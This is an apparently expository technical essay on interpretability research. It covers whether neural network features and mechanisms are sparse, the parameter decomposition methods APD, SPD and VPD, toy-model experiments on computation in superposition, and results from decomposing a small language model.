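Whether a network's features are sparse also depends on how we describe its activations. Suppose each input has one of ten colours and one of ten shapes, with all combinations equally common. Each colour is then on for 10% of inputs and each combination for 1%, so we can describe the same activations using 20 fairly dense features or 100 sparse ones.

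Some researchers object that this hardly matters, since either description can be useful. If we know how "red square" and "red circle" affect later layers, we can combine those effects to find the effect of "red". They add that a model doesn't work with our concepts anyway, and that learning which concepts its activations contain would already be a great success. Others reply that the same argument would justify describing a network neuron by neuron, since the neurons also contain all the information and we could recover the model's features from them by studying later layers. But a decomposition is meant to find those features, and if that requires information from later layers, the activations of one layer were not enough.

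The objection is reasonable if the goal is only to know what information is present, but it is weaker if the goal is to count mechanisms or predict what a network will do with new inputs. A network that has learned about purple squares and red circles, and reads colour separately, will probably recognise the colour of the first purple circle it sees. A list of composed latents gives no reason to expect this, because it has no latent for purple circles.

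*Interpretability in Parameter Space* suggests defining features by the mechanisms they activate. On this definition, "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism specifically for cats or cars, and "red square" is a feature only if it has one specifically for red squares. This would settle the colour example once we knew the mechanisms. It would also make the number of features depend on how we divide up the weights, and Cao and colleagues disagree with Bushnaq and colleagues about how to do that.

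### Mechanisms that never switch off

A network can afford some mechanisms that are always on if it gives them their own neurons. Take the layer of 4,096 neurons again, with circuits of width 8 and four rarely used circuits active at a time. The table shows how many circuits the layer can hold in total, using the formula for typical errors:

| Always-on circuits | Capacity if they have their own neurons | Capacity if they share neurons with the rest |
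|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 63,011 | 18,725 |
| 100 | 42,536 | 2,521 |
| 256 | 16,640 | 1,008 |

Ten always-on circuits take up 80 neurons and reduce the capacity by about 4%. If they shared neurons with the other circuits, z would rise from 4 to 14 and the capacity would fall by more than 70%. These totals are overestimates, like the earlier capacities.

We can also use the formula to estimate which circuits should have their own neurons. Moving one circuit out of the shared part of the layer removes d neurons from that part, which lowers its capacity by a fraction of about 2d/D. If the circuit is active on a fraction f of inputs, the move also lowers the average z by f, which raises the capacity by a fraction of about f/z. Separate neurons are therefore worthwhile if f is greater than about 2zd/D, which is only about 1.6% in this example.

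Some mechanisms can be always on under the thesis that z, the number of mechanisms used per input, must be small, because the average z is the sum of the mechanisms' frequencies. Ten mechanisms that are always on and 10,000 that are each on for 0.1% of inputs give an average z of 20. Each group contributes 10, but the ten add no noise to the others if they have their own neurons.

The previous-token mechanism that Bushnaq and colleagues found in a language model behaves like this. Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and the mechanism has one piece in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the other query pieces had very little effect. The model uses an average of 205 pieces per token, so these two are about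 1% of the pieces used on a typical token.

The method found only 15 pieces in use in that query matrix and 48 in the key matrix. Both matrices read from a space of 768 dimensions, so each piece could have a direction to itself. The example shows that a real model can contain mechanisms that are almost always active, but not that such mechanisms could work in a matrix where many others had to share the same space.

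The numbers of active features and active mechanisms can therefore combine in four ways. In the table, "few" and "many" refer to the mechanisms active on a single input, so one mechanism that is always on still counts as few.

| Features | Active mechanisms | Example | Can the mechanisms share neurons or dimensions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Few | The toy model of 2022, in which each feature uses one column of the weights | Yes |
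| Sparse | Many | 20 active features, each driving 50 mechanisms without gates | No, the noise is far larger than the signal |
| Dense | Few | 100 features that are each on half the time, with mechanisms that need ten of them at once | Yes, in the layers after the detectors |
| Dense | Many | 512 circuits that all run on every input and read features that are always on | No, each circuit needs its own neurons |

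## How the argument became a criterion for decomposing networks

To place a trained network in this table, we would need a list of its mechanisms, which training doesn't produce. Parameter decomposition methods try to find one. They split the weights into components that add up to the original weights, as the circuits do in the June 2025 construction, and look for the split in which each input needs the fewest components. This requirement is called minimality. It means that z, which the theory assumes is small, can be minimised when training the decomposition.

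### Keeping the top k components

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. APD treats all of a network's weights as one long vector. It trains a set of randomly initialized vectors of the same length, called components, to have three properties: they add up to the network's weights (faithfulness), the network needs only a few of them on each input (minimality), and the matrices inside each component have low rank (simplicity). Without simplicity, a single component containing the whole network would satisfy the other two. The three properties are meant to give the shortest description of what the network uses on each input.

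To train for minimality, APD runs the network twice on each input. After the first run, it estimates how much each component matters from how fast the output changes as the weights move in that component's direction. It then runs the network with only the sum of the k components with the highest estimates, and trains them to reproduce the original output. In effect, k is the average z, and the user has to choose it in advance.

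Lee Sharkey, one of APD's designers, discussed the method on episode 41 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2025). Filan asked why APD counts components per input rather than in total. One of their examples was a network made up of two unrelated networks, each handling half of the inputs. Suppose it has three layers and we split each layer into two components. Each input needs three components if every component belongs to only one of the two networks, but all six if every component mixes weights from both. The total is six either way, so only the count per input favours the correct split.

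Counting the components used on each input can't separate parts that are always used together. Filan gave the example of a car's steering wheel and speedometer, which both matter whenever the car is moving. Describing them as one component takes no more machinery than describing them as two, and lowers the count. Sharkey agreed that to tell two mechanisms apart, the method needs inputs on which only one matters.

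Choosing k was one of APD's main weaknesses. Researchers could tune k on a toy model until APD recovered the known mechanisms, but nobody knows the right answer for a language model. The estimates of importance were also unreliable, because they measured the effect of changing the weights slightly rather than removing them. Suppose an attention head gives one token a score of 10 and another a score of 0. Softmax then assigns 99.995% of the attention to the first token. Extrapolating from a tiny change suggests that setting the 10 to 0 would lower that share by about 0.05 percentage points, but the share actually falls to 50%.

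APD also needed too much memory, because every component was as large as the network. Researchers later split a small language model with about 28 million weights (not counting its vocabulary tables) into 38,912 pieces. Using APD with that many components would have required storing about a trillion numbers.

### Learned importances and random removal

In June 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) replaced the large components, the gradient estimates and the choice of k. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which each read one direction and write one direction. For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, storing a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers, while storing the whole matrix takes 2.4 million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so SPD can describe computations in superposition.

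Every subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. If g is 0, we should be able to remove all or part of the subcomponent without changing the network's output. If g is 1, all of it has to stay. Testing this directly for every combination of subcomponents would take far too many runs, so SPD trains small auxiliary networks to predict g. It then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

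m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. The mask can therefore take any value from g to 1. SPD runs the network with the masked subcomponents in place of its weights, and a reconstruction loss penalises any change in the output.

Setting every g to 1 would make the reconstruction loss very small without telling us anything. SPD therefore adds a minimality loss, summed over all subcomponents c:

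L_min = Σ |g_c|^p

Here p is a positive number that determines how strongly the loss penalises small importances compared with large ones.

Take the story about the princess again, at the word "lost". The main character is female, the text is in English and a pronoun may come next, so these three features are 1. A title such as "Mrs" is not due, so that feature is 0. Suppose a layer has three subcomponents. A helps to predict "her", B helps to predict "Mrs", and C favours English words:

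| Subcomponent | What its neurons compute with mask m | Output at m = 1 | Smallest m that gives the same output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(m × (female + pronoun) − 1) | 1 | 1 |
| B | ReLU(m × (female + title) − 1) | 0 | 0 |
| C | m × 2.5 × English, capped at 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

The last column gives the ideal importances. If r is 0.5 for all three, the masks are 1, 0.5 and 0.7, and the outputs are still 1, 0 and 1. If the auxiliary network predicted an importance of only 0.8 for A, its mask would be 0.9 and its output would fall to 0.8, which would raise the reconstruction loss. With the ideal importances and p = 1, the minimality loss for this word is 1 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.4.

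### Paying for weights and not for features

At the next word, "her", another pronoun is unlikely, so the pronoun feature is 0. Subcomponent A receives at most 1 − 1 = 0, whatever its mask, so its importance drops to 0. This lowers the minimality loss from 1.4 to 0.4, even though A still reads the "female" feature, which is still on.

A sparse autoencoder with one latent per feature would have three active latents at "lost" and two at "her". Each further dense feature would raise the autoencoder's sparsity penalty at nearly every word, but raise the minimality loss only where the network needed weights that act on that feature. Even the weights that write a dense feature add nothing to the minimality loss at a word if no later step uses what they wrote there. The minimality loss therefore implements the thesis by not penalizing features just for being dense.

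*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Braun and colleagues, introduces the successor to SPD, which has two measures of whether a subcomponent is active: causal importance and subcomponent activation. They differ in the same way. Subcomponent activation measures how strongly the current activations line up with the direction the subcomponent reads. Subcomponent B reads "female", so its activation is non-zero at every word, but its causal importance is 0 except where a title may come next. Braun and colleagues expect superposition to make activations interact with many more subcomponents than the output depends on.

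The two penalties also respond differently to splitting. Suppose both square each value before adding them up. An autoencoder could replace one latent of strength 1 with two identical latents of strength 0.5, which would lower its penalty from 1 to 0.5. If we split subcomponent A in half, the network needs both halves, so each has an importance of 1 and the penalty rises from 1 to 2. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* suggests that this is why its minimality loss works even when p is greater than 1.

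### Components made up for each input

A decomposition can satisfy minimality perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose a network has a single weight of 3, so it turns an input x into 3x, and its training inputs are 1 and 2. We could give each input its own component with a weight of 3 and add a third component with a weight of −3. The three components add up to the network's weight, and each input needs only its own component to get exactly the right output. But the network has only one mechanism, which it uses for both inputs.

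Braun and colleagues describe the general case. For each training input, we invent low-rank weights that produce the right output, without looking inside the network. A final component contains whatever is needed to make all the components sum to the network's weights. The result is a look-up table of the training data. It has the lowest possible count, one component per input, but we learn nothing from it about how the network computes, and it wouldn't work on new inputs.

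The masks rule this out because unneeded components must be removable in any combination. In the example, input 1 supposedly needs only its own component. The other two can then have any mask from 0 to 1, so the total weight can be anywhere from 0 to 6 and the output can be badly wrong. To keep the output at 3, all three components would need an importance of 1. The importance penalty would then be three times as large as for the correct description, which has a single component with a weight of 3.

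*Interpretability in Parameter Space* had already stated this stricter rule, but APD's training tried only one combination per input, the top k. Braun and colleagues say that training on such a test makes it trivial to get almost perfect outputs. Their method predicts importances with a transformer of about 540 million weights, roughly eight times the size of the model they decomposed. A predictor that large could easily learn which made-up pieces to switch on for each input if nothing checked the pieces that were supposed to be off.

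The rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the output on one input and a second set explains it on another, the two sets together should still give the right output on both inputs. Researchers could then start with single inputs and build up to an account of how the model closes brackets or chooses pronouns.

### Searching for harmful removals

Random masks test the rule only on average. Suppose 2,000 subcomponents have an importance of 0, and on every input half of them each add 0.004 to an output of 1 while the other half each subtract 0.004, so together they cancel. Random masks typically change the output by only about 0.05, because the changes mostly cancel too. Removing exactly the 1,000 subcomponents that subtract would change the output by 4, but random sampling would practically never try that combination.

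In April 2026, Braun and colleagues added a search for such combinations, because decompositions trained only with random masks could do worse than random guessing under the worst masks. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adjusts the values of r step by step to increase the error. Each training step runs three of these search steps, then updates the subcomponents to reduce the resulting error.

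VPD keeps the random masks as well, because they stop training from stalling early on and from concentrating too much on the worst cases. The full loss is

L = 0.5 L_adversarial + 0.5 L_random + β₁ L_min + β₂ L_freq + β₃ L_rest

The first two terms are reconstruction losses. L_min is SPD's minimality loss, averaged over tokens. L_rest penalises the part of the weights that the subcomponents leave out. VPD treats this remainder as one more component, whose importance is always 0, so the masks can remove it too and the subcomponents have to contain any computation that the network needs.

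VPD also lowers p from 2 to 0.4 during training. In the example, subcomponent C has an importance of 0.4, which adds 0.16 to the loss at p = 2 and 0.69 at p = 0.4. By the end of training, the minimality loss is therefore closer to a count of the subcomponents with nonzero importance.

### Eight pieces or sixty-four

Even with these tests, a low count can leave several mechanisms in one piece. For example, the 64 circuits in *Ping pong computation in superposition* also add up to eight rank-one pieces. Each layer has eight one-neuron blocks, and its other neurons carry codes for two block numbers, i and j. The input starts in block i. In the next layer, the code for j puts a large negative bias on every block except j, so only block j can be active. The layer after that sends the value back to block i, and so on.

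Each of the 64 possible pairs of i and j has its own weight for the step from i to j, so each pair is a separate circuit. The active circuit runs without error because every other block is exactly zero.

Each of the eight larger pieces is a row of the weight matrix, containing the eight weights that lead into one block. An input needs only one piece under either description, a single weight or a row, so the minimality loss is the same for both and doesn't favour the 64 circuits.

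Braun and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in practice. Some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when their reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. They therefore added the frequency penalty

L_freq = (1/N) Σ n_c log₂(1 + n_c)

where N is the number of tokens in a batch and n_c is the sum of |g_c|^p over the batch, which is roughly the number of tokens that need subcomponent c. Because of the logarithm, one piece that 800 tokens need costs more than eight pieces that 100 tokens need each.

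Suppose a batch contains 6,400 inputs, spread evenly over the 64 circuits. Each single weight is then important 100 times, and each row 800 times:

| Description | Minimality loss | Frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 64 single weights | 1 | 6.7 |
| Eight rows | 1 | 9.6 |

The penalty now favours the 64 circuits. Braun and colleagues chose its form mainly by trial and error, with some support from the idea that a description must specify frequently used pieces more precisely, and they don't claim it is the best choice. The penalty also depends on batch size. A batch ten times as large adds about 3.3 to the logarithm for every frequently used piece, which has much the same effect as giving the minimality loss more weight.

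The frequency penalty is higher for an always-on mechanism, but that doesn't guarantee the method will split it. A rank-one piece that all 6,400 inputs need has a penalty of 12.6. If we split it into two pieces and every input still needs both, the penalty doubles. Splitting lowers the penalty only if some inputs don't need both pieces.

### Counting ranks instead of mechanisms

SPD and VPD count pieces of rank one, so a mechanism of rank r counts as r subcomponents. The rotation that adds three hours to the time of day counts as two, and a circuit that uses 50 dimensions could count as 50 in a single layer. The minimality loss therefore measures the total rank in use, not z. This is a reasonable substitute in the theory of interference, because the worst-case capacity depends on zd, the total width of the active circuits, but it doesn't give the number of mechanisms. APD avoided this problem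 because its components could have any rank, and each counted once towards k.

Braun and colleagues identify mechanisms by grouping subcomponents that tend to be important on the same tokens. This can miss mechanisms in attention, where a piece of the query matrix acts at one token and the matching piece of the key matrix acts at an earlier token.

Grouping after training also makes the masks stricter than they need to be. Suppose an idle mechanism of rank two consists of one piece that adds 0.5 to the output and another that subtracts 0.5. The two cancel however much we scale the whole mechanism, but VPD masks them separately and can remove just one, which changes the output by 0.5. It would then treat the idle mechanism as active. Braun and colleagues don't know whether this causes serious problems in practice, and they suggest that future methods could group the pieces during training.

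### Do the pieces have to add up?

In the online discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), a reader objected that the faithfulness loss stops the method from doing anything useful. The reader argued that if the pieces of a weight matrix must add up to the matrix's linear map, SPD can find one piece per feature when there are few enough features, and otherwise can only return the whole map. The reader also expected the pieces of a network in superposition to add up to more than its weights, because several computations use the same weights.

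One of SPD's designers replied that the objection overlooks the nonlinear functions between the matrices. If a network applies one linear map to every input, as in the toy model with an identity matrix, SPD should return that map undivided. But if a matrix feeds neurons that are sometimes off, parts of the matrix are not needed on some inputs, and SPD can separate them. In the known constructions, the weights of the individual circuits do add up exactly to the weights of the large network. Circuits interfere because one circuit's weights act on another's activations, which can happen without counting any weight twice.

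The reader also believed that SPD could not find more pieces than the larger of a matrix's two dimensions. The designer was confident that it could, but had only a preliminary result from a tiny language model. The ping-pong construction shows that a faithful decomposition with more pieces can exist. Its 64 circuits fit in layers of 21 neurons, and on any input we can remove any combination of the 63 unused circuits without changing the output. The example doesn't show that training would find the 64 pieces.

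A narrower version of the objection is harder to dismiss. It concerns the matrices that write the outputs of each layer's neurons into the residual stream, from which there is a direct path to the model's predictions. The reader worried that SPD would fail to split these matrices because no neurons follow them on that path. The designer expects networks to use most of them as single linear maps anyway, because reading out each circuit separately would add a lot of noise. The faulty construction of October 2024 did read out each circuit separately, a mistake that Linda Linsefors pointed out.

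If the designer is right, we should find many separate mechanisms in the matrices that feed neurons and fewer in the matrices that read from them. SPD found this pattern in the toy model with 50 neurons and 100 features. But the reader pointed out that this model probably doesn't compute in superposition, and the designer agreed it was a weaker test than they had hoped.

### When idle circuits are not quite idle

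The search for harmful removals can also reject a correct decomposition. In most constructions with several active circuits, the idle circuits contribute a little noise. Suppose 2,000 idle circuits each add or subtract 0.004 from an output of 1, with signs that vary randomly between inputs. The total noise is typically about 0.18, similar to the second-layer error in the earlier example with 2,048 circuits, four of them active. Removing idle circuits at random changes the output by about 0.1, but removing only those that subtract on a particular input changes it by about 4.

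Braun and colleagues conclude that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. To meet it here, VPD would have to mark nearly all of the idle circuits as important, even though the network is a model case of sparsely active mechanisms. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* had predicted that such constructions would meet the requirement with errors no larger than the network's own noise. The errors do stay that small for typical combinations of removals, but not for the worst ones.

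In the earlier example with 2,000 subcomponents, the same 1,000 subtracted on every input, so one mask was harmful on all of them. The signs of noise change from input to input, so a mask that does great harm on one input changes the output by only about 0.13 on another. A single mask that must push the outputs for 100 inputs in the same direction can shift them by only about 0.3 on average.

Braun and colleagues therefore make the search use the same mask for every text in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition. During training they use an approximation that takes less compute. Each position in the batch keeps its own mask from one batch of texts to the next, so the search has only a few steps to adapt to any one text.

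Braun and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how robust a decomposition should be. They suggest considering which removals someone might want to make. To erase a model's knowledge of biology, for instance, we would remove the subcomponents that matter for biology and expect everything else to work as before. We would be very unlikely to accidentally choose the combination that exploits the noise on some unrelated text. Their decomposition withstood about 20 steps of the search but failed badly at 160, and they think decompositions can be made much more robust.

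They also accept that the idle circuits in such a network contribute slightly to its output. They propose predicting how much each subcomponent matters, instead of giving it a nearly yes-or-no importance, so that the same decomposition could provide a short, rough description or a longer, more exact one. The number of active mechanisms, z, would then depend on the error we accept. If four circuits are in full use and 2,000 others each change the output by 0.4%, z is 4 when we ignore changes below 1% and 2,004 when we ignore only those below 0.1%.

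## What trained networks show

Training may not produce the networks that theorists design. Researchers first checked this on toy models for which they thought they knew the right answer, but some of those answers were wrong.

### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* tested attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) on a network with a single layer of 50 neurons, trained to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 features. Each feature was on for 1% of inputs, with a value between −1 and 1. The trained network had a lower error than the obvious solution, which gives 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignores the other 50. It treated all 100 features about equally, although for an input of 1 it returned about 1.6 instead of 2.

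APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. To check that the components did separate jobs, the experimenters repeatedly removed half of them at random. The output barely changed if they spared the components for the active features, but the error rose sharply if they removed those too.

But the separation was incomplete. Some components also held part of a second function, so removing them made the network's output worse whenever that second feature was on. The choice of k, the average number of active components per input, caused much of the problem. A batch of 2,048 inputs has about 2,048 features on, but with k at 1.28 APD had to use 2,621 components, so it spread some functions over several of them. With k at 1, it spread fewer functions this way, but more components held two complete functions. In a two-layer version of the network, limiting each component to rank one in each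 layer almost eliminated both problems, because a rank-one matrix can't hold two of these functions.

A more basic problem is that the network may not have been performing 100 separate computations. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) traced the network's low error to the way features enter and leave it. Each feature has a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and a direct path carries the features past the neurons to the output. Because the directions are not quite perpendicular, this path also adds or subtracts about 3% of every other feature to each output. The neurons therefore correct for this interference as well as computing the ReLUs.

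Ignoring half of the functions gives a squared error of 0.083 per active feature, and the trained network reached about 0.06. When the experimenters removed the leaks, training no longer got the error below 0.083. When they made the leaks larger, the error fell almost in proportion, up to a point. They also trained a network with leaks and then continued without them, and its error immediately jumped to 0.083 or higher. In the paper version, they report that the neurons concentrate on the roughly 50 directions that matter most for fitting the leaks.

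So APD had found 100 separate components in a network whose advantage came from accidental overlaps between its inputs. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which found 50 pieces acting together in the output matrix of this toy model, probably described it better. The removal test didn't reveal the problem because it only checks whether the components can be separated, not whether the network needed to share neurons to compute them.

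The experimenters also varied how often the features were on. When each was on for 5% of inputs or less, the networks spread every function over several neurons. At 20% or more, they stopped sharing neurons, giving half of the functions one neuron each and replacing the other half with a constant. But each function belongs to one feature here, so the numbers of active features (s) and active mechanisms (z) rose together, and we can't tell from this result which of them made the networks stop sharing.

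### A loss that rewards sharing

Sharing neurons does little to reduce squared error in a network this small. Suppose one of the 100 features is on with a value of 1. A network that handles only half of the features is either right or off by 1, so its average squared error is 0.5. Another network stores all 100 features along random directions in 50 dimensions and scales its read-outs down to a third to limit the leaks between features. The active feature then reads 0.33 instead of 1, which adds 0.44 to the squared error. Leaks into the other 99 read-outs add another 0.22, so the total is 0.66, which is worse than without sharing.

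If we use the fourth power of the error, ignoring half of the features still gives a loss of 0.5, but sharing gives only about 0.2. Nearly all of that 0.2 comes from the error of 0.67 on the active feature, and very little from the small leaks. This rough calculation leaves out the ReLUs, which can remove some of the leaks, but it shows why the choice of loss can determine whether training leads to superposition.

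Lucius Bushnaq suggested changing the loss, and in 2026 other researchers tried it. They removed the direct path, so there were no leaks to fit, and trained the 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLUs using the fourth power of the error as the loss. Each feature switched on its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron served about 12 features. The error was nearly the same for every feature, with a standard deviation of 3% of the mean. When trained with squared error, the same network learned half of the ReLUs and ignored the rest.

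The researchers confirmed that these sets of neurons work as codes by taking the activations that one feature produced and placing them on another feature's neurons. The network gave the second feature's output in every case. Once the researchers knew which neurons belonged to which feature, they could describe most of the network with three numbers: one weight for the neurons in a feature's set, one for all the others, and a scale for the read-out. A network built from these numbers had a loss only 13% higher than the trained network's.

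This is good evidence that training can find computation in superposition, at least in one layer. Every power above 2 that the researchers tried gave the same kind of solution. Language models, however, train on a different objective, maximising the probability of the correct next token, and it is unclear how strongly that rewards sharing.

### Every neuron contributes to every AND

Training can also find a shared solution that looks unlike the designed ones. In *Compressed Computation*, Adam Newgas trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, three of which were on at a time. There are 4,950 pairs, and most of the networks had 1,000 neurons. A second layer of weights, large enough not to be a bottleneck, read all the answers from those neurons.

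Every neuron in the trained networks read every input, whereas each neuron in the theoretical design by Hänni and his co-authors reads a small random selection. Each trained neuron's weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern.

For any pair of inputs, this divides the neurons into four groups. Group A has the positive weight for both inputs, group C has the negative weight for both, and groups B1 and B2 have one of each. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on, their outputs are:

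| Inputs that are on | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4 × (A + C − B1 − B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Only the first | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND. The other active inputs add noise, but each group contains many neurons, so averaging removes much of it. For every pair, each neuron belongs to one of the four groups, so all 1,000 neurons contribute to all 4,950 answers. Newgas found the same solution over a wide range of widths. Even with 4,950 neurons, enough to give each AND its own neuron, the trained network spread every computation over the whole layer.

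This seems to contradict Linda Linsefors's expectation that each circuit will use only a small fraction of the neurons, but these networks are small for a test of the theory. In the design by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron connects to a fraction (log m)²/√D of the inputs, where m is the number of inputs and D is the number of neurons. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, this is 67%, which is not sparse. With 100 inputs, it would take about 4.5 million neurons to bring the fraction down to 1%. Newgas also penalised large weights during training, which favours many small connections over a few large ones.

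Newgas estimates that the squared noise in an answer grows as s²/D, so doubling the number of active inputs requires four times as many neurons to keep the noise the same. With ten or more inputs on, training often produced worse solutions, especially when there were no more neurons than inputs. One of these solutions computed each AND as 0.4 times the number of its two inputs that were on. Ten active inputs make 45 ANDs true, while three make only three true, so s and z rise together here too.

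### Adding the noise of earlier layers

Newgas's networks receive exact inputs and pass their results straight to a read-out. The noise that returns through idle circuits from the second layer onward therefore doesn't arise in them, and they don't need connections to block it.

The write-up of the June 2025 construction proposed a substitute for training deep toy models that needs less compute. Noise is added to the inputs of a one-layer model, as if an earlier layer had produced it. When Linsefors tried this, her circuits connected sparsely to the neurons only when she added the noise. She takes this as weak evidence that networks have no very different way to filter the noise.

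She published no figures, and she describes the experiment as unfinished. She also used squared error, which she thinks is probably the wrong loss for encouraging superposition, because a network trained on it will readily put two circuits on exactly the same neurons. Training with the fourth power of the error produced sparse connections without any added noise, so noise from earlier layers isn't the only possible cause of them.

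Her experiment tests only one step in the argument for a small z, namely that circuits must leave most neurons free to block noise. Testing the conclusion itself would require training a network with several shared layers and varying how many circuits are active while keeping the density of the features the same.

### From toy models to a language model

Christensen and Smith applied parameter decomposition to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). They first trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a special token appears twice, the second time at the end. The transformer had to output the token that followed the first occurrence. Using SPD, they found one piece in each of five weight matrices and 11 in the sixth, which carries the identity of the token to be copied.

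On average, about five of those 11 pieces were active at that token. If we treat each of the 128 possible tokens as a feature, only one feature is on, but copying that token takes several pieces. Christensen and Smith explain that the final position has to distinguish all the tokens, which needs more than one dimension. So even in a simple trained transformer with sparse features, more pieces can be active than features.

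Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 Small, but only for two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf, and found 96 active pieces in total. Removing the directions of the pieces specific to one athlete greatly reduced the probability of that athlete's sport and had little effect on the other sport's. However, two sentences leave much of the network's weights unused, and a decomposition could use them for computations that the original network doesn't perform. Christensen and Smith noticed this risk and added losses computed with only some of the layers replaced at a time.

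In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed a whole language model, using a much larger sample of text. The model has four layers and 67 million weights, including its vocabulary tables. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) left 9,972 pieces that the model uses at least occasionally, of which it uses an average of 205 per token:

| Layer | Pieces in the layer | In use per token | Share in use |
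|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

The share of pieces in use equals their average frequency, so a piece in this model is needed for about one token in 50 on average. The number in use varies almost fivefold between layers, but the share stays between 1% and 3%.

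By itself, this small share isn't evidence that the model works with few mechanisms. VPD penalises every piece in use, so it would report a low number for almost any network if the penalty were strong enough. What matters is how well the model still works with only those pieces. The usual measure is the loss on new text, which is lower for better predictions:

| What remains of the model | Loss | Stage of its own training at which the original was equally good |
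|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All 9,972 pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| The important pieces and random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A loss of 2.71 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.94 corresponds to 19. So when it uses about 2% of its pieces at each token, the model still predicts text reasonably well, but no better than it did after an eighth of its training.

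Most of this gap comes from removing pieces that VPD marks as unneeded. Restoring all of them lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.72, and restoring random fractions of them gives almost half of that reduction. Each piece may hardly matter at a given token, but their combined effect is significant. The result therefore supports a small z for a rough account of what the model does. An exact account would need more pieces, and nobody has measured how many.

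### When the removals are chosen to do harm

Bushnaq and colleagues also ran a harder test than random removals. They searched for removals that change the model's predictions as much as possible, using the same removal strengths for all 128 texts. They measured the change as a KL divergence, which is 0 when two models make identical predictions. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320.

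For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8. After 160 steps, removing only supposedly idle pieces makes the model much worse than this uniform model. The altered model gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original.

The damage is probably this large because many of the pieces marked as idle make small contributions in a consistent direction. Noise from idle circuits probably isn't the cause, because that noise varies from text to text and the same removals had to work on all 128 texts. The test shows that 205 isn't a reliable count of everything the model uses, but we can't infer from it how many pieces are wrongly marked, because errors could also grow as they pass through the four layers.

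### The comparison with transcoders

Comparing the results with those of another method on the same model helps us judge the trade-off between count and accuracy. Bushnaq and colleagues trained two kinds of transcoder. A per-layer transcoder imitates one layer of neurons, and a cross-layer transcoder has units that can write to several layers at once. They replaced all four layers of neurons with the transcoders and measured how much the loss rose.

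With each method trained in its usual way, VPD gave a smaller rise in loss than transcoders for the same number of active units. This was true whether the count was of active units per weight matrix, active units per reconstructed layer or total weights in the active units. But the usual training favours VPD in this test, because VPD learns to preserve the final predictions, which the test measures, while transcoders learn to reproduce each layer's activations.

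Bushnaq and colleagues therefore retrained the transcoders to preserve the final predictions too. They had to choose whether each transcoder sees clean activations from the original model or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. For per-layer transcoders, this choice made a large difference:

| Method | Rise in loss when tested as trained | Rise in loss under the other condition |
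|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean activations | 0.18 at best | About 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on activations with errors | 0.32 at best | About 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD, pieces with an importance above 0 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD is no longer the most accurate method for a given number of units. With 16 active units, for example, transcoders trained on clean activations raise the loss by 0.23, and VPD raises it by 0.42 under the same condition. But VPD's result hardly depends on the condition, while the transcoders fail when it changes. They have partly learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of imitating what each layer does. (VPD's rise is larger here than the 0.23 for the whole model, although this test replaces only the layers of neurons, so we shouldn't compare the two evaluations directly.)

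The matched comparison is more informative for the thesis. VPD does not need far fewer units than transcoders for the same accuracy, as it would be expected to if language models had sparse mechanisms but no comparably sparse description in terms of features. VPD's advantage is that its units are part of the model's own weights and keep working when other parts of the model change.

The pieces also depend on the random starting point of the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD twice and matched each piece to the most similar one in the other run. The average similarity was 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match and untrained pieces score 0.01. Each piece has two directions, which makes it harder to match than a single direction. On single directions, VPD scored about 0.5, slightly better than transcoders trained to preserve the final predictions. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored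 much higher, with 0.81 for the per-layer kind. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition. If they are right, researchers might agree on roughly how many pieces a model uses per token without agreeing on what the pieces are.

### Is this model short of room?

The thesis applies to networks that run more computations than they have room to run separately, and it isn't clear that this model is one of them. Each of its 24 weight matrices can hold 768 pieces without any overlap between the directions they read or the directions they write, so the model has room for 18,432 pieces, almost twice the 9,972 that VPD found. In each of the second and third layers, VPD found fewer pieces across all six matrices than the layer's 3,072 neurons.

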